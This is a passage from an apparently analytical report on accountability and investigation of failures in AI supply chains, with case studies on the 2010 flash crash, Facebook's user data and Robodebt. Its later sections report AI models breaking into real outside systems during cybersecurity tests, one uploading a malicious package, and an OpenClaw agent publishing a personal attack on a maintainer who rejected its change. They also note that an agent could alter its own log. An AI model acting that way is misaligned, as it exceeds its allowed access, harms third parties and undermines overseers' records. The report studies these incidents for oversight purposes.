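The council will also want to know who was at fault, but each organisation can argue that it was not. The cloud provider can say it gave notice that it would withdraw the old version, the developer can say it never offered its model for judging medical need, and the integrator can say it connected what the council had bought.

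In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a government's decision, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common answers. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who had little to do with the decision, and blaming the whole organisation leaves no particular person to answer for it. He proposed instead that an individual official is responsible to the extent that she helped cause the outcome and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

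By that test, the vendor is fairly clearly responsible. Its choice to switch versions automatically helped cause the drop, and nobody forced it to switch without testing. It can plead ignorance, but testing the new version on a few dozen old letters would have shown the difference. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson's proposed safeguards include creating additional oversight bodies and assigning conflicting responsibilities to different entities. The council might, for instance, give the decision to accept an update to someone other than the manager who has to keep the tool running.

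The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Groups and organisations usually produce computer systems, and their products may include components that others developed. As Cobbe and colleagues recount, she also observed that software vendors were demanding strong property rights over their products while denying, as far as possible, any accountability for them. (Who must pay for the harm is a separate question, for the courts.)

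*No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes responsibility shared within one organisation from responsibility shared between several. The council has both problems. One of its managers bought the tool, a technician accepted automatic updates, and the head of housing told officers to stop reading letters, so no one person would be answerable even if a single company replaced all its suppliers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which weak record-keeping along the chain of organisations makes it hard to find where the failure happened or who can repair it. In the council's case, the auditor was lucky that the vendor had logged the version.

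### How far each supplier can see

When Nissenbaum was writing, a vendor typically assembled its components into a product and sold copies. Cobbe and colleagues argue that many suppliers now keep their components and run them as services. A supplier can therefore change its component after the sale, as the cloud provider did in April. Data passing between the companies' systems links them into a chain, and often nobody controls the whole chain.

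They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see who contributes or how. A company generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with. In the council's chain of six, if everyone could see two steps in each direction, the vendor and the cloud provider would each see five organisations, including themselves, and nobody would see all six. If everyone could see only one step, nobody would see more than three. An investigator with the power to question all six could combine their partial views, but the auditor has a contract with only one.

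The chain may also differ from one application to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a service that detects a face in a video and only then triggers a separate service to identify the person. Similarly, the housing tool might first send a letter in Polish to a translation company. The full structure of a chain may be apparent only after it has produced an outcome.

Cobbe and colleagues also argue that effective risk management becomes difficult, if not impossible. The developer doesn't know all the ways customers will use its model, and the customers don't know how the developer made it, so often no one can assess both. The housing case suggests that this is too pessimistic about some risks. The auditor found an unfair pattern by comparing scores, without knowing anything about the training. But by then the tool had been producing wrong rankings for weeks, and she found the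 pattern only because one man complained.

Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they do not measure how much of the supply chain companies can see. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

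An academic who had devised a general method for optimising models could think of no worries about his own project. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components declined full responsibility for the underlying framework and said that "final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for defence customers was closer to the users, but programme managers dealt with them, and he thought he should not be part of those conversations.

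Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity. Dividing software into modules makes it easier to inspect, but it also lets engineers ignore what lies outside their modules, including the people the finished product might hurt. They even have a respectable reason to do so, since separating concerns is good engineering.

One engineer looked beyond her own module when a client asked her team for what it called object tracking. In the training videos, she saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night, and she realised that the system would record a worker's rest as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. An investigator should therefore ask who handled the data as well as who signed the contract, because the person who watched the videos may be the only one who knows what they show.

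The horizon also depends partly on how a company distributes its work. One participant's firm offered its software both as a free open-source download and as a download that required registering an email address. He preferred registration because it let the firm know who its customers were. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) similarly found that how developers release a model and what information they provide with it may affect who can take responsibility for its risks.

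These interviews show where engineers think their responsibility ends, but not how much power each engineer actually had or whether a colleague was dealing with the problem. The sample was small, and 26 of the 27 participants were men. Still, the pattern recurs at very different points in the chain, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one kind of company.

### What suppliers must disclose, and what they do disclose

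The EU's AI Act requires some suppliers to pass information to the organisations they supply. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which would probably include a tool that helps decide who receives public housing. The provider of such a system, roughly the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work (in this case, the council). These instructions must cover the system's capabilities, accuracy and known limitations. A company that develops a general-purpose model must also give documentation to businesses that build the model into their own systems.

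Article 25 of the Act requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and capabilities the provider needs to comply, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains. The European Commission's official summary, *Article 25*, mentions an exception for open-source tools. It adds that a firm that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, while the original provider must still cooperate and supply the necessary information. If the integrator had sold the housing tool under its own name, it would have taken on the provider's duties, and the vendor would have had to help it.

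None of these duties requires anyone to give the council a complete list of the organisations in the chain. Most of the information passes between organisations next to each other in the chain, so the vendor would receive the model's documentation and the council would receive instructions for the tool. CERRE also points out that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the fixed roles in the Act. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

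Developers can publish more than the law requires. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 developers of large general-purpose models a point for each of 100 items of information they disclosed. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 55 of the items were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

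Companies disclosed least about the upstream resources behind their models, where the auditor could trace no further, scoring 9.2 out of 34 on average. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored at most three. Nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider, the only upstream item that a large majority disclosed. The auditor could therefore expect to learn whose computers trained the model, but probably not much about the people who rated its answers. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of 26 model cards (the documents in which developers describe their models), found that the cards largely neglected questions about sourcing, most of which concerned social and labour issues.

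Complexity does not explain these gaps well. IBM scored 95 overall and earned every upstream point, although it too trains large models with data and equipment from many sources. Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that developers selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many upstream points as the rest. Commercial customers can make disclosure a condition of buying, and a large public buyer could do the same.

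A developer can also earn the point on the index by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the party it depends on to provide it. This rule is sensible because the answer would tell the auditor whom to ask next.

Documentation looks somewhat better by the standards of the AI Act. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the Act's documentation criteria. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42, with an average of 26.9. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose makers designed it with the Act in mind, scored highest.

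### Mapping the chain from public documents

An investigator can search what companies and journalists have already published instead of waiting for each supplier to answer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) automated this search for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They began with 36 developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software searched Google for news of each developer's partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model then read the pages and recorded who supplied, financed, owned or regulated whom. The resulting dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. After removing unclear entries and any organisation that appeared in fewer than three rows, the researchers had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

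The evidence for most links is thin. The researchers counted reports of the same kind of relationship between the same two organisations within a month as one relationship. About 80 per cent of these relationships appeared in only one document, 12 per cent in two and 8 per cent in three or more. One document may be enough if it is a signed announcement. Even when there are several documents, they can disagree. In February 2026, 31 documents described Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. One reported a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, while another reported that Nvidia was close to investing roughly $20 billion.

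To check the language model's work, the researchers compared 50 random entries with their sources. They confirmed 45 in full. They could not check four others, in some cases because the page no longer existed, and one entry described an established relationship as a proposal. That is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could still be around one in ten. The check tested only links that the software had found, so it doesn't show how many the software missed.

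Cen and colleagues used several measures of how far activity is concentrated in a few companies. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all companies have equal shares of the links and approaches 1 if a single company has them all. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the companies' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Its reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same figure. Four companies with a quarter each have an HHI of 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so the reciprocal is four. For established links between companies, the results were:

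| Type of link | Companies | Gini | Share held by top 10% | HHI | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

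Computing and hardware are the most concentrated, with 740 companies but the same level of concentration as if there were only about 18 equal ones. This helps overseers because many chains are likely to pass through the same few suppliers, so a regulator that understands those suppliers well knows something about thousands of downstream services. But a fault at one of these suppliers could also affect many services.

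The figures count reported relationships, however, so a small research partnership can count as much as a huge supply contract. The researchers think that weighting companies by revenue would probably show even more concentration. But the searches started from 36 developers, so those companies would dominate the results to some extent even if the industry were evenly spread. The claim that concentration is rising is weaker still. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10 per cent have both trended upwards since the end of 2022, but so has 1/HHI, which rises when concentration falls.

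Government buyers are far down the AI supply chain. The researchers ranked organisations with at least 50 links by whether they mostly supplied others or mostly received supplies. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC scored highest, at 1.60. The lowest scores went to the United States (−0.79), India (−0.74), American federal agencies (−0.70) and the American military (−0.67). These public bodies must answer to citizens for how they use AI, yet they are far removed from the companies that know how its components were made. They are also large enough for journalists to write about. A council mentioned in a single press release could easily fall below the 50-link threshold and be left off the filtered map.

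Despite these gaps, Cen and colleagues' dataset is good evidence that people can follow complex AI supply chains. With it, tracing relationships across a long chain often takes seconds. The dataset includes reports that ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A client of IBM might not have known about this arrangement. The dataset can therefore extend the accountability horizon by a step or two without any supplier's cooperation, and software can keep it up to date far more cheaply than a team of researchers could.

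The map shows only the published part of the industry. The searches were in English with the location set to San Francisco, and the software could not read many pages behind paywalls. Companies do not announce every deal, and they may exaggerate in their press releases about the deals they do announce. If the map shows no link between two organisations, an investigator can't conclude that none exists.

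Accurate records of which organisations have worked together can also lead to a false conclusion about who contributed to a decision. Suppose the auditor finds that a labelling firm has worked for the model developer. The firm may have labelled photographs for a different product, or its contract may have ended two years before the developer trained the version that arrived in April. The developer's records could show whether the firm worked on that version. The auditor would still need the vendor's log to establish that this version scored the father's letter, and the council has a right to see the log only if its contract with the vendor grants one.

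## Reconstructing a failure and testing whether complexity caused it

If the vendor had refused to open its log, the housing auditor could not have explained why the father fell 148 places. The council might then have told the father that the system was too complex to explain, when in fact the explanation was in a log that the vendor controlled. An investigator can expose such an excuse with the access test, by asking whether a competent person with full access and reasonable time could have understood the outcome.

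Applying the test to a real failure requires defining its terms. Understanding an outcome means being able to give the order of events and name a change that would have prevented it. A competent person may work with a team. Full access means having every existing record and the chance to question everyone involved. If a record was never made, the investigator has to ask whether someone could have made it at a reasonable cost. If so, the barrier was neglect. A reasonable time depends on what the answer is for. Five months may be soon enough for a legislator drafting a rule, but it is too long for an applicant who has fourteen days to appeal.

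Nobody can apply this test with certainty because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence comes from failures that investigators with real powers later examined.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of fears about European government debt. Shortly after 2.40 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back near $40 within minutes.

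The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the fall. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traced the fall to a mutual fund company's 2.32 p.m. order to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, but this time it used a program that finished in twenty minutes.

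The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. But volume was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one fourteen-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The formula counted these trades like any others, so the program sold faster as buyers withdrew.

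At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically, and some firms had withdrawn from the market altogether, so sell orders were matched with token bids of a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

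The regulators published a preliminary report after twelve days, with facts but no real explanation. The final report took almost five months. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser, explains why it took so long. The futures contract traded on a single exchange, so the CFTC assembled its records within weeks. Shares traded on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases, and a dedicated team needed three months to combine the records. People who knew the market warned that nobody could reconstruct the trading to the millisecond. The staffs mostly worked with minute-by-minute totals and accepted that they might miss anything that happened within a minute.

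Teams of twenty or more people also interviewed traders and exchanges, holding up to four interviews a day. The interviewers expected to hear about clashes between the exchanges' rules for halting and rerouting orders. Instead, traders said prices had moved so fast that they couldn't tell whether the figures on their screens were real, so they had stopped trading to be safe. Order records could not have shown this, because a withdrawn bid looks the same whatever the trader's reason.

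The Chicago exchange that ran the futures market contested the official report, according to Fortune (2016). In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means trying to move prices by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

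Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. They examined futures orders millisecond by millisecond and found that his sat too far from the current price to have had much effect. Their data fitted the staffs' explanation. But they could not see the instructions of the other trading programs, and if some of those programs were looking for orders like Sarao's, nobody could now rule out that route. They also found that one public feed of share prices had fallen as much as 90 seconds behind, and could not say whether the delay was a cause or a symptom. (Berman had said that most firms supplying bids used other feeds.)

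Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another article called *The Flash Crash*, propose that the traders who normally keep futures and share prices in line stopped doing so, which left the big seller, the company blamed for the crash, dependent on buyers in one market. According to an account in INSEAD Knowledge, the seller made most of its trades after the link between the two markets had failed, and they cost it an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million.

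The regulators understood the crash well enough to name a change that would have helped. Obvious candidates are a price limit on the selling program and trading pauses that start everywhere at once. Which of several causes was necessary for the crash is still disputed. Some of that uncertainty comes from lack of access, since the firms presumably knew what their programs did. The rest seems to come from real complexity, because hundreds of programs and people were reacting to one another and no one can rerun the afternoon. Piecing together the crash took weeks from one exchange's records and months from many exchanges' records. Shares were a bigger job, with almost 8,000 securities trading that day, but Berman still blamed the delay on the lack of a common record. With one, he said, "I could have delivered this speech a few months ago."

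### One user's data at Facebook

Facebook had a single owner and far more time. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, some users sued the company and asked what data it held about them. The court appointed a special master, an official who would settle disputes over evidence. In March 2022 he asked two senior engineers where Facebook stored one user's data.

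One of them answered, "I don't believe there's a single person that exists who could answer that question." The company had identified 55 systems that might hold such data. When the special master said that somebody must have a diagram, the engineer replied that Facebook's staff wrote few such documents and that the code was often its own design document. The Intercept, an American news outlet, published the exchange that September. The company said after the hearing that it was unsurprising that no single engineer knew where every piece of user information was.

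The engineer said that a significant team effort could answer the question, although people have often cited this testimony as proof that Facebook could not find its users' data. The access test allows a team to do the work, but Facebook apparently had nobody whose job was to assemble the information, unlike the aircraft carriers' crews, whose separate units stayed in contact.

An investigator with access to all 55 systems could find much of a user's data without a diagram. She could create an account under a distinctive invented name, use it for a few weeks, and then search each system for the name. This would miss any system that filed the user under a number, so she would have to search for the account's numbers too. Inferences would be the hardest to find. If a model had classified the user as probably pregnant and stored this as one value in a long list of figures, no search for the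 account's name or numbers would show what the value meant.

For the data users had supplied, then, the barrier was mainly neglect and partly a lack of will. In February 2023 the judge ordered Facebook and its lawyers to pay about $925,000 for using delay, misdirection and frivolous arguments in the dispute over evidence, including evidence about the plaintiffs' own data. The barrier is less clear for inferences, since a team might have spent months looking for them and still missed some.

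### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a rule that anyone can check by hand. The welfare agency based each fortnight's benefits on what the recipient had earned in that fortnight, while the tax office held annual earnings. A computer compared the two, and where they differed, the agency asked the recipient to explain, sometimes years later. If the recipient could not produce payslips, the agency divided their annual earnings by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

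Suppose, with simplified rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for the first half of the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the second half and correctly receives the full benefit. Her annual earnings are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| Period | Earnings per fortnight | Benefit due | Benefit paid |
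|---|---|---|---|
| In work, 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Out of work, 13 fortnights, true earnings | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Out of work, 13 fortnights, averaged earnings | $1,000 | $50 | $500 |

Based on the averaged figure, the agency should have reduced her benefit by $450, half of $900. It concludes that it overpaid her by $450 thirteen times and sends her a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing. The tax data and the division are correct, and averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount all year. But people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year have usually earned unevenly.

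When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. She called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. It also found that the proposal sent to Cabinet left out the need for new legislation. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts of this kind. The agency did not appeal those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other recipients never heard of them. Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman,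 who investigated in 2017.

A lawyer with the statute and one recipient's file could have found the fault in an afternoon, and the government's own lawyers didn't need a file. The failure lay with officials who had the answer and carried on. More transparency about the software would not have helped much on its own, although a letter showing the division by 26 might have let many recipients spot the error themselves.

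### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

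In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal anything. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's system during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

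A competent person with the configuration files could work out how the models reached the internet, because that depended on a setting. It is harder to explain why the models discounted the evidence. A record of a model's actions can show which warning signs it met and what it did next, but the cause may lie in its training, in numerical parameters that no one can interpret. Burrell described this kind of opacity, which remains even with full access. A tester can keep a test from reaching real systems without knowing the cause, by checking the connection before starting. But someone deciding whether to trust the same model with a company's network needs to know why it discounted the evidence.

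An overseer judging such incidents also needs to know who discovered each one, how long after the break-in, and from which record. An alarm from the company's own monitoring within the hour shows that its records are adequate for detecting break-ins, but if the owner of the damaged system complained a month later, the company may have had good logs that nobody was reading. Anthropic both ran the tests and assessed the evidence, so its disclosures alone can't establish whether the four incidents were the only ones. British government testers separately reported another, which is a reason to let outsiders look for incidents too.

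### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a fallacy

Simple rules and settings explain a great deal, which is consistent with the computer scientist Joshua Kroll's argument in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018). He argues that people who call a computer system inscrutable are examining its machinery when they should be asking who decided to use it and why.

Kroll starts from the fact that somebody builds or buys every system for a purpose and at some point decides that it is good enough. That person must have had reasons, and an overseer can demand them. She can ask what the system was for, which alternatives its designers rejected and how they tested it. She can also study inputs and outcomes without looking inside the system. Kroll's example is an investigation by ProPublica, an American newsroom, of a tool that predicts whether people under arrest will offend again. The reporters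 found that the tool wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

Kroll reasons that if both routes are open in principle, a system is opaque in practice because someone has closed them. The people in control may be withholding the design documents, or they may never have written any. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can build any system, even one that uses random numbers, to repeat exactly what it did before. Kroll calls failing to do so malpractice where it matters, as in public decisions. In a footnote, he answers Burrell's point about complexity by saying that complexity is a choice. Aircraft are complex, yet their makers give firm guarantees about how they will perform.

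He concedes that some programs resist analysis for mathematical reasons, that auditing outcomes is not guaranteed to reveal the mechanism behind them, and that evidence does not lead to accountability if the authorities ignore it. He also admits that hardly anyone has worked out what counts as sufficiently responsible engineering, so his charge of malpractice lacks a clear standard.

Robodebt fits his argument almost perfectly. The scheme's purpose, its method and the legal objection to it were on file, but recipients didn't know this because they were in a weak position relative to the agency.

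Facebook fits Kroll's account less well. Kroll expects the people in control of a system to understand it at least well enough to say why it suits its purpose, and in that sense Facebook did, since its advertising made money. He uses advertising as an example himself, and says that a company's inability to explain why one person saw a particular advertisement is merely a design choice. But he has in mind the power relationship between a system's controllers and the people it affects, and at Facebook the controllers could not easily answer the question either. Years earlier, staff had chosen to skip the documentation, which left their successors with a system that would be expensive to map. The engineers in the hearing could hardly undo that choice by deciding to be open.

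The flash crash is the hardest of the four cases for Kroll. Nobody designed that afternoon's market as a whole or decided that it was fit for purpose. Exchanges wrote their own rules, regulators approved them, and hundreds of firms ran their own programs. Each firm could perhaps have made its own program repeatable, but repeating the crash would have required all the programs, the exact order in which messages had travelled between rival companies, and the frightened people who switched their machines off. Kroll could answer that regulators chose to permit such a market without a common record. That is true, but it explains the three months better than it explains the disagreement that followed.

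His approach gives the more useful half of the answer about Anthropic's tests by directing attention to the people who set them up and what they checked beforehand. It explains little about why a model continued after encountering evidence of a real network.

So "fallacy" is too strong a word for all four, but Kroll's suspicion is a good starting point. In each case, the investigators' most immediate obstacle was something people had decided or tolerated, such as a missing common record or an ignored legal opinion.

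### Agents that call other agents

Unlike the trading programs of 2010, which had narrow tasks, AI agents can choose their tools and partners as they work. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" to describe how components' effects build on one another along a supply chain.

Neumann and Singh give the example of a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a third-party AI service classifies them together as a crisis. The company's server receives a crisis plan, a language model turns it into a therapeutic reply, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Neumann and Singh argue that the usual audits would miss the cause. An auditor who tested only the language model would not see the earlier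 messages, and one who tested the finished chatbot would see it overreact but not learn which component was responsible.

An investigator with a record of each handover could explain this particular failure quite easily. She could submit the sentence again without the late-night messages and see whether the service still reported a crisis. If she could switch each of five components on or off, she would have 2⁵ = 32 combinations to try. Twenty components would give 2²⁰, just over a million, and she would need the record to choose which few to test.

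Neumann and Singh also write that unintended failures become inevitable when components interact in ways that no single participant can observe. This claim goes beyond their evidence, because they argue from illustrations and do not measure how often cascades do harm. Their argument is stronger for agents that assemble a chain of services on the spot, because an auditor who approved one chain has learned little about the different chain an agent assembles a month later.

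Chance makes matters worse. Many agents give different answers to the same request, so a second run may not reproduce the failure. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in fifty runs, an investigator needs 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again:

1 − (49/50)¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

If the harm requires two agents to make independent mistakes in the same run, and each mistake occurs in one run in fifty, she needs about 7,500 runs. Kroll proposes making the system repeatable, for example by saving the random numbers it used. An organisation can do this if it runs the whole system. It doesn't help when an agent called another company's service and that company has since replaced its model, as the cloud provider did in the housing case. The only evidence left is then a saved copy of what the service returned.

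Responsibility spreads in much the same way. *No One to Blame* uses the term "recursive diffusion" for chains of actors that keep growing, as when an agent creates sub-agents that create others. If each agent creates three more, then over four generations one request produces 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 new agents. The person who approved the request may not know any of them exist. The paper's evidence for this condition is fairly thin, with eleven passages in the literature it reviewed and four in its interviews, though that may only be because such systems are new.

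They turned their findings into 20 questions about conditions that prevent accountability and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. An OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a maintainer had rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer before anyone could have stepped in. Its name and history passed for human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

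The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions. The severity of that result is hard to judge because they chose OpenClaw as a compelling case and did not ask the same questions of an ordinary payroll program for comparison. They also worked from three public sources, without the full access an investigator might have. The agent's operator stayed hidden for a week because of secrecy, not complexity, and need not have if the hosting services had known who was running the agent. Secrecy does not explain the uncertainty about why the agent wrote the attack, since by the researchers' account the operator could not determine that either.

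*No One to Blame* argues that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort" as long as they stay as they are, but it allows that changing them may make accountability possible. This is closer to Kroll's view than the quoted phrase suggests, because Kroll would call the arrangement a choice. The practical disagreement is about how much has to change. OpenClaw might need a rule that every agent carries the name of a person who can be reached, while a market of competing agents could have to be redesigned.

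### Records that have to exist beforehand

An investigator can hire experts and demand documents after a failure, but she cannot go back and record what happened. The cases suggest that someone has to keep six kinds of record from the start.

| Record | What it lets her establish | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The version and settings of each component, with dates | Whether something changed before the failure | Housing list, Anthropic's tests |
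| What each component received and passed on, timed by a common clock | Where the error entered | Flash crash |
| Which person or agent started each task, and which agents it created | Who could have stopped it | OpenClaw |
| Where each kind of personal data goes, including copies and inferences | What an organisation holds about one person | Facebook |
| The purpose, the legal advice and the options rejected | Whether anyone knew of the fault | Robodebt |
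| Alerts, complaints and lost appeals, and who read them | How long the fault went unnoticed or ignored | Robodebt, Anthropic's tests |

The most damning evidence about Robodebt was legal advice, not the technical records that engineers tend to think of first. The reasons for people's decisions are the easiest evidence to lose. The flash crash investigators learned why traders had withdrawn from the market only because they started interviewing them within weeks, while the traders still remembered. An AI agent's written explanation of its own actions is a weak substitute for such testimony. Kroll warns that a system will explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and that people tend to believe a plausible explanation from a machine.

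Computer-generated logs can be wrong. The British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters based on faulty data from its Horizon accounting software. An AI agent that can edit files might also alter its own log, deliberately or by accident. The log should therefore be stored where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them, and a second party, such as the service the agent called, should keep its own record of the same exchange.

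Such records are expensive to keep and can take years to set up, as the American stock market shows. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across every exchange. According to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash, that the trail was fully in place. The SEC had expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, partly because trading volumes had far exceeded the forecast of 58 billion records a day.

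Because of privacy concerns, the SEC has also let the exchanges remove names, addresses and birth years from the audit trail, so regulators who want to know who placed an order still have to ask through older systems. In August 2026 the SEC's chairman called for fundamental changes to the trail in a published letter (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The law firm Katten notes that the agency has even asked whether to abolish the trail and develop another.

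A welfare office can keep a much smaller record. For each claim it could store the figures the model received, the model's version, the score, and the name of the person who made the decision, perhaps a page of text in all. It should keep that page for at least as long as the claimant can appeal or the office can demand repayment. People pursued under Robodebt had to find payslips several years old, while the agency held only an annual income total.

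## What legislators can learn and check

A page of records for each claim is useful only if somebody asks to see it. An Australian legislator could have found the fault in Robodebt by asking how the agency calculated people's fortnightly income, provided it answered honestly. But she would have needed a reason to ask about that calculation rather than the many others a government makes.

A legislator has four tasks in overseeing a system, and each requires a different kind of understanding. To notice a problem, she has to recognise that separate complaints share a cause. To question those responsible, she needs to know who holds the relevant record and what a full answer would contain, or she may accept a vague one. To write a rule, she has to foresee how officials will apply it in awkward cases, such as when someone receives eight months of back pay at once. To check whether the rule works,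 she needs the same figures from before and after it took effect.

### Waiting for complaints

Members of the United States Congress rarely inspect government agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that they had sensibly chosen another method of oversight, in reply to critics who called this neglect. The paper compared routine inspection to a police patrol. A lecture summary from MIT OpenCourseWare describes patrols as centralised, active and costly, and says they include reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. Under the alternative, called a fire alarm, legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to watch an agency, such as access to information, and step in when somebody complains.

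A patrol spends much of its time checking offices that are doing nothing wrong. With an alarm, the people who are harmed do the watching, and a legislator who helps them earns their gratitude. She needs to understand only their complaint, not the whole agency. This works well when a town loses its bus service, because passengers notice on the first morning and know whom to blame.

Relying on constituents' complaints works badly when people can't recognise the harm or its source. Suppose an agency refuses 200,000 claims a year and 10,000 of the refusals are wrong. Half of the people wrongly refused realise there was a mistake, one in ten of those suspects the scoring model, and one in twenty of those writes to a member of parliament. If the resulting 25 letters are spread at random across a parliament of 250 members, only about one member will receive more than one letter, and the others will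 see an isolated grievance or nothing.

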